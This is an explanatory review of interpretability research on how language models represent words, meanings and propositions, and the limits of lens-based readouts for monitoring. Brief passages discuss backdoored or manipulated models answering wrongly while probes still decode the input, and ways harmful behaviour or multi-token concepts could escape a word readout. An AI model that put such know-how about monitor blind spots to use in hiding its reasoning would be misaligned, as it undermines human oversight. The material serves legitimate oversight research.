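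1. Write a string of random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). Start a new line and repeat the random string, then the first token, "w".
2. Make a corrupted version in which different random tokens replace the entire first line, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Record one head's output at the last random token of the second line in the intact version, and paste it into the same place in the corrupted one.
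4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

A token head, which copies one token at a time, would make "w" more likely at that point. If a head makes "ax", the token after "w", more likely, that suggests it carries the whole word. To find token heads, the team replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next one. Some heads made later random tokens more likely, but the largest such effect was less than a third of the largest effect for real names.

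The two searches found mostly different heads, which also attended to different tokens. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window", the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to "ane", the word's last token.

To see what each kind of head does, the team replaced its outputs with average values and had Llama-2-7b continue lists of ten words with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. When the team disabled the token heads instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy English words in either condition, since either kind of head is enough for that.

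Disabling 32 token heads also made Llama-2-7b paraphrase a literary sentence it was supposed to copy exactly. It wrote "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines" and "many times" for "in many cases", and it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, with its own token heads disabled, rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression. The team compares this to deep dyslexia, in which a person with a brain injury may read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot".

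The information the concept heads carry also seems to be independent of language. The team took the heads' outputs from a prompt translating a word from Spanish to Italian and pasted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Pasting the outputs of another group, known as function vector heads, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The concept and the language could therefore be changed separately, which is hard to explain if the model simply finds an English word and translates it.

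The division isn't perfect. A few heads seem to copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a word, and the results for the older model Pythia-6.9b were less clear. Disabling the concept heads also separated translation from copying less sharply for single-token words, which matters here because "false" is usually a single token.

### Arithmetic with meanings and spellings

If concept heads carry meaning, their weights should show where in an activation the meaning is. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used this idea to filter activations from Llama-2-7b. Each head has a value matrix $V$ and an output matrix $O$, and the product $OV$ turns what the head reads into what it writes. Adding these products for the 80 top concept heads gives a "concept lens":

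$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{\text{top 80 concept heads}} O V$$

The top 80 token heads give a "token lens" in the same way. Each lens maps one vector to another, rather than to words, and keeps the information its heads would normally pass on.

The researchers then tried the old analogy test from word vectors. They ran "She travelled to Athens" through the model, recorded the activation at the end of "Athens", and did the same for other capitals and countries. If the activations reflect the relation between a capital and its country, Athens − Greece + China should be closest to Beijing. With raw activations, this worked in 47% of cases. After applying the concept lens, it worked in 80%, about as often as the model gave the right capital when prompted with five examples.

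The pattern reversed for spelling analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing, where the token lens worked best. Feucht and colleagues report on the study's web page that it reached around 80% accuracy, compared with around 30% for raw activations. Plural nouns, which differ from the singular in both meaning and spelling, worked with either lens. Plural verb forms worked only with the token lens, probably because they reflect grammatical agreement rather than a difference in meaning.

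These results explain why raw activations can look muddled. An activation for "Athens" holds the word's meaning, its spelling and much else, and whatever is irrelevant to an analogy adds noise. But the results don't show that meaning and spelling are stored separately. With 80 heads, each lens uses all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. Accuracy held up when the researchers cut this to 256, so each kind of information fits in a small space, but the two spaces could still overlap. The test was also fairly easy, since the right answer only had to beat the other words in the same task. For three kinds of grammatical analogy, including "big" and "bigger", a control that added up all the model's heads did at least as well as the selected heads.

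### Same word or same meaning?

The concept lens selects the part of an activation where meaning is likely to be. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of words with several senses measures what happens without such a selection. They condense it into one number, the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

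Each $M$ is the average similarity of neuron activity for one of the four kinds of sentence pair. In LLaMA-2-70B, averaged over its layers, $M$ was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that used synonyms and so shared only the meaning. The difference is 0.041, and the reported ratio of this difference to the full range from "neither" to "both" is 0.45, so the full range must be about 0.09.

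A ratio of 0.45 doesn't mean that the word accounts for 45% of the similarity. Suppose that sharing a word adds $a$ to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds $b$. Then the numerator is $a - b$, the denominator is $a + b$, and the word's share of the total is

$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{lex}}}{2} = \frac{1.45}{2} \approx 73\%$$

That leaves 27% for meaning. A ratio of zero would mean that word and meaning contribute equally, not that the word has no effect.

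This calculation assumes that the two effects add together. Ait Hou and Hwa tested the assumption and found deviations below 0.04 in every model. They call these small, but 0.04 is almost half of a range of 0.09, so the 73% is only a rough guide. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which probably makes meaning look weaker than it is. The ratio also varies with the text used. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 0.29 on a collection of texts from the 1960s and 0.57 on Wikipedia, though a shared word outweighed a shared meaning on both.

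The paper is less convincing about where the effect comes from. As a control, Ait Hou and Hwa computed the ratio from the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that enter the model before any layer has run. If the ratio inside the network exceeds this baseline, they argue, the network hasn't merely inherited the effect from its input. Their own figures mostly fail this test:

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer |
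|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, are below the baseline from the start. GPT-2 is slightly above it in the first layer, drops below it in the second and stays there. The two largest models in the table are far below it by layer 5. A simpler explanation is that the word's influence enters mostly through the embeddings, and that later layers weaken it but don't remove it.

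Ait Hou and Hwa also report that a few directions account for most of the imbalance. In GPT-2, removing 20 of 3,072 dimensions cut the gap between "same word only" and "same meaning only" from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. However, the paper's table lists a rise of 0.031 in same-word similarity and a fall of 0.116 in same-meaning similarity after the removal of 50 dimensions, which would widen the gap. The sizes of these changes fit the reported reversal only if their signs are swapped. This may be a simple slip, but it makes it hard to rely on the claim that the effect is easy to remove.

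### Features that ignore a word's sense

Sparse autoencoders ought to help with this mixture. They break an activation into many learned features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each stands for a single concept. Ait Hou and Hwa checked how these features in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M respond to words with two senses. Depending on the layer, 18–36% of the features active for such a word responded about equally to both senses. Using four times as many features in GPT-2 made little difference.

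The 18–36% figure shows that many features don't distinguish between senses of a word, such as a river bank and a savings bank, but not all of these features detect words. The paper's main example is a GPT-2 feature that responds equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically generated label describes it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form. But a feature that is active on nearly half of all inputs, and for hundreds of unrelated words, can't identify any particular word either. It might track grammar, position or something else.

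Some neurons do distinguish between senses of a word, though they make up less than 1% of the neurons in most layers. In GPT-2, disabling those tuned to one sense of a word raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 2.62 on sentences using that sense, but by only 0.10 on sentences using the other. Disabling the same number of neurons that don't distinguish the senses changed it by less than 0.2 either way. Such a small group would barely affect a comparison of all the neurons at once.

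### Paraphrases against look-alikes

Falsehood belongs to whole claims, so the more relevant question is whether wording also dominates when models represent whole sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences:

- **Anchor:** "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- **Paraphrase:** "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
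- **Distractor:** "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The distractor differs from the anchor by one word but contradicts it. For each layer, the researchers turned every sentence into a single vector, either by averaging the activations over all its tokens or by taking the last one. The layer passes if the anchor $a$ and the paraphrase $p$ are closer to each other than either is to the distractor $x$:

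$$d(a, p) < \min\{d(a, x),\; d(p, x)\}$$

If the distances were random, a layer would pass a third of the time.

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 confused wording with meaning at every layer, though less often in later ones. Versions trained to follow instructions did no better than the originals in the first half of the network, but improved faster from layer to layer in the second half. Models trained to judge similarity of meaning were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They still struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as whether pizza boxes were open or closed, or a relation, such as inside or outside.

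The same weakness affects BERTScore, a tool people use to rate summaries. It compares activations, which is supposed to make it sensitive to meaning and not just wording. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that shared many words with the expected wording but weren't summaries. BERTScore rated them at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases.

Reading deeper layers may not avoid the problem, because the results don't show models steadily turning words into meanings. Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify the current token. Its accuracy was high at first, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. At about 40–60% of the depth, performance on many tests of meaning also stalled or got worse, and confusions between paraphrases and look-alikes were most frequent. Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio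 also changes unevenly with depth. In LLaMA-2-13B, it fell to 0.26 by layer 10, rose to 0.48 at layer 20, and was back at 0.26 in the last layer.

This is compatible with Wendler and colleagues' concept space, which in Llama-2-70B began only halfway through the layers and lasted until nearly 90% of the way through. But it rules out generalizations such as "middle layers hold concepts", so a researcher who wants to read falsehood from a particular layer has to test that layer.

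Distances between whole vectors are also limited because they count every direction, including those the model hardly uses for the task. A model may place the two motorcycle sentences close together and still correctly answer where the motorcycle is, as long as later layers use the few directions that differ. Similarity tests show what dominates an activation, but researchers have to change part of the activation and observe the effect to find out what the model uses.

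### How much of a concept lies along word directions?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector $c$ with up to 16 J-lens directions $v_i$, each of which belongs to one token in the vocabulary:

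$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i v_i + r, \qquad w_i \geq 0$$

The sum is the part of the concept that word directions can express, and $r$ is the rest. The sum accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

Next, the researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. If the model was going to say "soccer", they swapped the vector for soccer with the one for rugby, and counted the swap as a success if "rugby" reached the top five candidate answers. They did this with each part of the vector separately.

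In a second experiment, they used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, the model might have to work out "China" before answering. They built a vector for the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it, and split it using 25 J-lens directions. The word-indexed part made up 10–15% of the variance. A swap from China to France counted as successful if the model's top answer became the correct one for France.

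| Swapped part | New item in the top five when naming it | New answer ranked first after an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| Word-indexed part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with word directions held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The method accounts for part of the gap between 59% and 5%. J-lens directions are by definition those that make the model more likely to say particular words, and the task was to say a word. The researchers also scaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling enlarged it about fourfold and left the rest almost unchanged. The result shows that word directions are far more effective for their size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

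The unspoken step is a fairer test because the model never says the swapped concept. The word-indexed part still had more than twice the effect of the rest, but the rest's 28% is substantial. That figure dropped to 6% when the researchers held the word directions at their original values. They conclude that the rest works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the word directions. That may be right, but holding those directions fixed also keeps the old concept in place. The model then has "China" in its word directions and "France" in the rest, and the test shows which has the stronger effect. It doesn't establish that the rest would have no effect if the word directions held neither concept.

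A direction that belongs to a word can also do more than make the model likelier to say that word. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap from France to China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. When it works, later layers are using the direction labelled "France" as the concept of the country, from which they get facts such as its capital.

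Other uses of a concept don't depend on these directions. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" throughout the question that followed. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect when the passage contained a sentence in French. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must have been using the information that the text was Spanish through some part of its activations that the swap didn't reach.

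## What does a list of words leave out?

A concept can affect a model's answer without any word for it appearing in a readout. The vocabulary may have no single token for the concept, or the model may use the concept without its name becoming readable. Some vectors that make a model perform a task produce gibberish when projected onto the vocabulary. Even a complete list of active concepts would leave out how they fit together, such as which of two people is the nurse.

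### Concepts longer than one token

In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a transcript about blackmail, and the J-lens ranked the fragments "black" and "ext" at the top. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it has no score of its own, and a monitor searching the readout for that word would have missed it. Averaging the scores of a word's pieces didn't help. Adding their directions doesn't work either, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

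One remedy is to build a direction for each longer word. For about 12,700 common words, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that led up to the word but stopped just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of each passage, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for coordinates that tend to vary together. The resulting "template lens" showed "blackmail" directly. It found four-token words about as often as single-token words, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumped ahead to the answer. It also can only find words on the researchers' list.

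Concept Lens, which Gong, Huang and Wang introduce in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, needs no fixed list. In their main example, the prompt asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first think of a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could just as well be the start of "black coffee". Concept Lens searches for the whole phrase in two steps:

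1. **Propose.** Take tokens from the J-lens ranking, including some from further down, as possible beginnings of a phrase. For each one, show the model the original text and let it complete the phrase.
2. **Score.** Put each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Turn the activations over the Paris sentence into a vector for the candidate, and compare it with the activation under study.

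The candidate is the only part of the second prompt that varies, so any consistent difference in the activations over the Paris sentence must come from it. The vector for a candidate $C$ is

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t - \mu_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at position $t$ of that sentence, $\mu_t$ is the usual activation there, and the weights $\alpha_t$ are the same for all candidates. If the vector comes from a different layer than the activation under study, a further calculation translates it. The score then depends on the angle between the two, after the J-lens has carried both to the final layer:

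$$\text{score}(C) \propto \cos\left(\text{norm}(J v_C),\; \text{norm}(J h)\right)$$

Single tokens get a score by the same rule, so phrases and tokens compete in one list. In the example, "black hole" came first.

To check that $v_C$ captures a whole word, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a vector from each pair of pieces. They looked for its closest match among the J-lens directions of the 500 original words. The right word came first at least 98% of the time in all five models. The first fragment's direction, or the average of both fragments' directions, matched the right word at most 66.8% of the time.

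The main test used 2,400 prompts, each of which implied a multi-token concept without naming it. On average, the concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when Concept Lens used the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it used the R-lens. The template lens managed 21.7%. The results for the R-lens version show where it fails:

| Model | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | In the top ten if researchers add it to the candidates |
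|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6% | 61.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6% | 55.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0% | 40.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

Scoring works well once the right phrase is on the list, so the main difficulty is finding that phrase. In Qwen3.6-27B, the method never proposed the right phrase for 57% of prompts. In those cases, the phrase's absence from the final ranking is no evidence that the activation lacked the concept. The template lens has the same problem, because its list contained only about a quarter of the concepts even with 38,400 entries.

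These figures come from a lenient test, which counted a concept as found if it reached the top ten at any layer in the middle of the network. But the test may be strict in another way, since a model might answer a question without using the intermediate concept the researchers had in mind.

A more serious worry is that the model is given the original text when it proposes candidates. "Black hole" might be on the list only because any reader of the text would think of it. To address this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced the activation with one from a similar prompt that implied a different concept. The ranking shifted towards that concept, so the ranking does depend on the activation.

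They also swapped one concept's vector for another's inside the model. In 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the top ten and the old answer dropped out. With the template lens, this happened in at most 9.8% of trials.

Longer phrases can reveal things that would be hard to recognise from single tokens. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle about who is youngest, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but Concept Lens favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the inconsistent version and "youngest person" for the other. In another pair, the model read the same words in two conversations, and "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic one and 4,930th in the sincere one. These selected examples don't show how often such phrases appear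 when nothing is contradictory or ironic.

A model's vocabulary also limits what a readout can show. Chinese characters carry more information than English letters, and Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Neel Nanda's team noticed these tokens in J-lens readouts where the kind of text was unclear. For example, after "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". They were less common when more text made the kind of text clear. Steering against them also made Qwen worse at identifying the kind of text, though the team considers these results preliminary. If a model with a mostly English vocabulary does the same thing, a token-based lens may have no token that can show it.

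### Properties in use without their names

Even a concept with its own token may not appear in a readout. As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the model had to name the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for other properties. The model supplied a past-tense verb where the passage needed one, but "past" reached the top ten only when the model had to say when the events took place. It also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared in few positions or none unless the model had to give it.

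In their experiment on line lengths, the model read passages with line breaks at a regular width and continued them, breaking its own lines at about the right column. It must have tracked the width somehow, but no number appeared among the top three tokens anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the width of one passage, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

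The researchers then swapped the J-lens directions for 40–49 with those for 60–69. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The unchanged line breaks add little evidence, because the swap exchanges the strengths of two directions and so changes little if neither direction was active. The readout had already suggested that the numbers weren't active during continuation.

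Gurnee and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing routine processing from flexible use. On their account, the model writes a property into the word directions when it has to report it or calculate with it, but can handle routine tasks such as line breaks without doing so. The distinction isn't precise enough to predict which tasks will need the word directions. A word can also appear when the task doesn't depend on it. In the earlier experiment with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model continued the text as when it had to name the language, but replacing it affected only the naming task.

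It is hard to use a question to find out what a model was already doing. If a researcher asks whether Paris is in Italy and then finds "false" in the readout, the question may have caused the word to appear. The model might have represented the claim as false earlier without "false" appearing in the readout, or it might not have evaluated the claim until the researcher asked.

Most of what lies outside the word directions may be fairly mundane. When Gurnee and colleagues compared these directions with the features found by sparse autoencoders, only a small fraction of the features lined up with them. The rest were mostly about syntax and other bookkeeping. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes as routine as a line break, and it might then not show up in a J-lens readout.

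### Function vectors

A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" will usually answer "slow", because it infers the task from the examples. Researchers can extract a vector that stands in for the examples:

$$\text{FV} = \text{average } h \text{ with examples} - \text{average } h \text{ without examples}$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt. Adding this function vector to the activation for a new word can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. The vector carries something like "give the opposite", so one might expect a readout to show "opposite", or at least some possible answers.

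Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this on twelve tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities and the first letters of words, with six models of 7–9 billion parameters. Function vectors for the past tense, plurals and translation into Spanish reached over 90% accuracy in some models. But when Nadaf projected the function vectors onto the vocabulary, the top 50 tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, such as "aday" and "oman". On average, only 0.3–3.5% of them, depending on the model, were correct answers to any item in the task. The vector for first letters was a partial exception. In one version of Llama, about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the right ones for particular words.

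Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode an instruction to compute an answer, not the answer itself. This is plausible, since the same vector has to produce "cats" from "cat" and "dogs" from "dog". But Nadaf counted answers, whereas a vector for plurals might be expected to show the word "plural". The vectors also worked best in early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, where the logit lens tends to give nonsense whatever the activation contains. Nadaf didn't try the J-lens or the R-lens, which might do better there. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which function vectors' vocabulary projections made sense. The safest conclusion is that a vector can control a task even when the logit lens shows nothing relevant in it.

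Nadaf also makes the stronger claim that steering works even where the lens doesn't reveal the answer at any layer. Across 72 combinations of task and model, steering and the lens both passed 10% accuracy in 58, steering alone in ten, and the lens alone in three. The most striking case is capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy, while the right token was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of items.

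However, the two measures differ in ways that could produce this gap. The lens result came from the model without steering. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered model, the best result for capitals was still only 7.8%. That is suspicious because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so it would have shown the expected token if the steered model had been about to write it for most countries.

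The scoring is a likely explanation. Steering counted as successful if the right capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens had to find one particular token straight away. An answer such as "the city of Paris" would pass the first test and could fail the second. A space before the word could have the same effect, since "Paris" with and without a space are usually separate tokens. So this case may reflect the form of the answers more than hidden information.

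Two follow-up tests don't resolve the problem. A tuned lens brought only one of the 14 cases listed in this part of the study above the threshold, but Nadaf's version could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it couldn't undo a rotation. A small neural network trained to read the answers recovered them in five of the original ten cases. For first letters in one version of Gemma, its top-ten accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens and 34.6% for the same network trained on shuffled answers. This shows that the activations contained information about the letters, but not necessarily in an unusual format, because a trained network can also learn to correct a mismatch between tokens.

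The effects of steering also differ between models. For object colours in one version of Mistral, adding the function vector raised the logit lens's accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. The vector itself contained no answer that the lens could read, but it led later layers to produce one.

### Who is what?

Suppose a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Anna is a pilot." A perfect word readout might list "Greg", "nurse", "Anna" and "pilot", but it would give the same list if Greg were the pilot and Anna the nurse. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the J-lens. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are active, but not how the model has connected them.

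One way to find the connection is to test for a whole proposition, as Belinda Li and colleagues did in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). Some of their texts described what each of several beakers contained, then gave instructions that changed the contents. To test whether a particular beaker ended up with a certain amount of a certain colour, the researchers wrote that proposition as a sentence and ran it through the same kind of model that had processed the text. A trained probe then compared the result with the activations for that beaker.

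The probe had to predict the beaker's final contents from activations at the words that described its original contents. This was possible because the models, BART and T5, let earlier tokens take in information from later ones. The activations could therefore reflect the current state even where the words were out of date. But the researchers had to supply every proposition they wanted to test, which would quickly become impractical in a less restricted world.

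A more general method needs to find out how the model connects the parts. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that it does so with tags, which they call binding IDs. In a simplified form, the activations for the example would be

$$h_{\text{Greg}} = f(\text{Greg}) + b_1 \qquad h_{\text{nurse}} = f(\text{nurse}) + b_1$$

$$h_{\text{Anna}} = f(\text{Anna}) + b_2 \qquad h_{\text{pilot}} = f(\text{pilot}) + b_2$$

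where $f$ stands for the content of each word and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the tags. Asked what Greg does, the model would look for the job with Greg's tag. The tags would be hard to see in a vocabulary readout, because no ordinary word means "belongs to the first pair".

The hypothesis predicts that changing a tag will change the answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a direct test of this. The researchers average the activations at the name in the question over many prompts, separately for people from the first and the second pair. They then subtract one average from a new activation and add the other. If the model is using tags, a question about Greg should now produce Anna's job. They estimate the averages from half of the names and test on the other half, so success can't depend on having learned particular words.

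Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to turn activations into complete statements, such as the earlier "Greg lives in Italy". Once separate probes have found the names and jobs, the method matches them in a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which connected items resemble each other. If $B$ is the matrix that projects activations onto those directions, the similarity of a name and a job is

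$$s(\text{name}, \text{job}) = (B\,h_{\text{name}}) \cdot (B\,h_{\text{job}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this projection gives (1, 0) for Greg, (0.9, 0.1) for "nurse", (0, 1) for Anna and (0.1, 0.9) for "pilot". Greg's similarity is 0.9 to "nurse" and 0.1 to "pilot", and Anna's is 0.1 to "nurse" and 0.9 to "pilot". The output would be WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Anna, pilot).

Feng and colleagues trained their probes only on simple English templates, but the probes also worked when the researchers rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish. The Spanish result shows that the probes didn't rely only on English word forms. It fits evidence from translation experiments that models have representations of meaning shared across languages.

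The propositions that the probes decoded from the activations also still matched the text in three situations where the model's answers did not: when text in the prompt manipulated the model into answering wrongly, when the model had a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), and when gender stereotypes distorted its answers. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models often represent their input correctly and go wrong when they turn it into an answer. This would be valuable for monitoring, since comparing the decoded propositions with the model's answer could expose a false answer even if no word like "false" or "deceive" appeared in a readout.

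However, Feng and colleagues used a fixed set of relations and properties, and the relation comes largely from the design of the probes. If a name and a job belong together, the method outputs "WorksAs". As described, the procedure includes no check for negation or tense, so "Greg is not a nurse" and "Greg used to be a nurse" might produce the same statement as "Greg is a nurse".

Later work suggests that a single kind of tag doesn't explain how models retrieve connected items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three signals. If the text says that Ann loves pie and the question is who loves pie, the model could look for the name in the same list position as "pie" (positional), look for the name connected to the word "pie" (lexical), or follow a pointer directly to "Ann" (reflexive). By exchanging activations between prompts, the researchers found all three signals at the last token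 before the answer. The reflexive signal depended on layers 6–12 at the earlier names and objects, and the other two depended on layers 12–19.

They also tested how the information reaches the last token. When they blocked both the direct route from the word in the question and the route through the token after it, accuracy fell from 98% to 6%. So the information needed to answer passes through the question. A binding probe applied only to the original names and jobs may therefore describe what the model could retrieve, but not necessarily what it does retrieve for a given answer.

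Stories in which things change are harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about seven boxes that each hold up to three objects. The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each of 100 objects. With these probes, they didn't find a consistent record of all the boxes' contents in Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream at the last token. Such probes can easily look better than they are, because if the objects are spread evenly over the boxes, a probe that always outputs "not in this box" is right about six times out of seven.

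If this result holds more widely, no readout of the last token alone can fully describe the situation, even if it handles phrases and connections well. The model may leave the relevant facts at earlier positions and combine them only when a task requires it. A proposition missing from one position could then be spread in pieces across other positions, or the model might still be able to work it out.

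### A proposition and an attitude to it

Even if we recovered "Greg is a nurse" from a model, we still wouldn't know the model's attitude to it, such as whether it believes this or merely supposes it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, in which one system records another's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. It could also record the reasons for each attitude.

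A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at a given moment. He distinguishes these from beliefs a person keeps even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the lasting beliefs would be in the weights and the active attitudes in the activations. A readout of activations should therefore leave out most of what a model knows. If nothing about Paris appears while the model is writing about cooking, the readout hasn't necessarily missed anything.

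None of the methods that Chalmers reviews can produce such a log yet. One method locates a fact by damaging the model's activations and finding which ones must be restored to bring back the right answer. Researchers used it to find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited the model to say "Rome". The edited model even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the change depended on the wording. Given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also notes that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that it finds something closer to words than to propositions.

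Ordinary probes need a separate classifier for each proposition, and someone has to know whether the proposition is true in each training example. In Chalmers's view, they capture something like belief, but it isn't clear how to extend them to goals or probabilities. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, though they can't have a feature for every possible proposition. Chalmers suggests using sparse autoencoders to find the concepts and binding probes to connect them. Some features might stand for attitudes, such as uncertainty, but he doesn't consider this established.

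It's also debatable whether a language model has beliefs or goals in the human sense. Chalmers avoids this question by using a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. What it would take for a model to believe something in a stricter sense is a further question, and it matters for probes that are said to detect truth. But even on the broader notion, WorksAs(Greg, nurse) is only part of an entry in a thought log, because it leaves out whether the model accepts that Greg is a nurse or is only tracking what the text says about him.

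## When "false" or "fake" appears in a readout, has the model judged something false or fake?

A word can also appear in a readout when the model hasn't made the judgement that the word suggests. If "fake" ranks high while a model reads an email, the model may have decided that the email is fake, or the email may just be about counterfeit handbags. Experiments on Claude show that a text can easily put a word into the readout.

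### Priming by mention

In the experiment described earlier, Claude had to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it with many targets, either telling the model to think about the target, telling it to ignore the target, or giving no instruction about it. They counted how often the target reached the top of the J-lens readout at any layer and position in the copied text. This almost never happened without an instruction. It was common with "think about X", especially in larger models, and much rarer but still possible with "ignore X".

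The readout therefore seems to follow what the model is attending to. But only the prompts with an instruction contained the target's name, so the name alone could have caused much of the difference. In an appendix, the researchers tested this by naming the target without any instruction. For items in a category, such as animals, and for arithmetic expressions, the results were roughly as follows:

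| What the prompt says about the target | How often the target tops the readout |
|---|---|
| Nothing | almost never |
| It is irrelevant to the task | well below a bare mention |
| Do not think about it | about as often as a bare mention |
| A bare mention | on most trials |
| Concentrate on it | slightly more often than a bare mention |

These readings came from the copied sentence, not from the part of the prompt that named the target. A mention can therefore affect the readout many tokens later, so a monitor can't avoid the problem by skipping the positions where the word "fake" occurs.

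The readout depends on more than which words appeared earlier, though. Calling the target irrelevant made it appear in the readout much less often than merely mentioning it did, even though both prompts contained the word. The model seems to keep a word available unless the context suggests it won't matter, which is still far from judging that something is fake.

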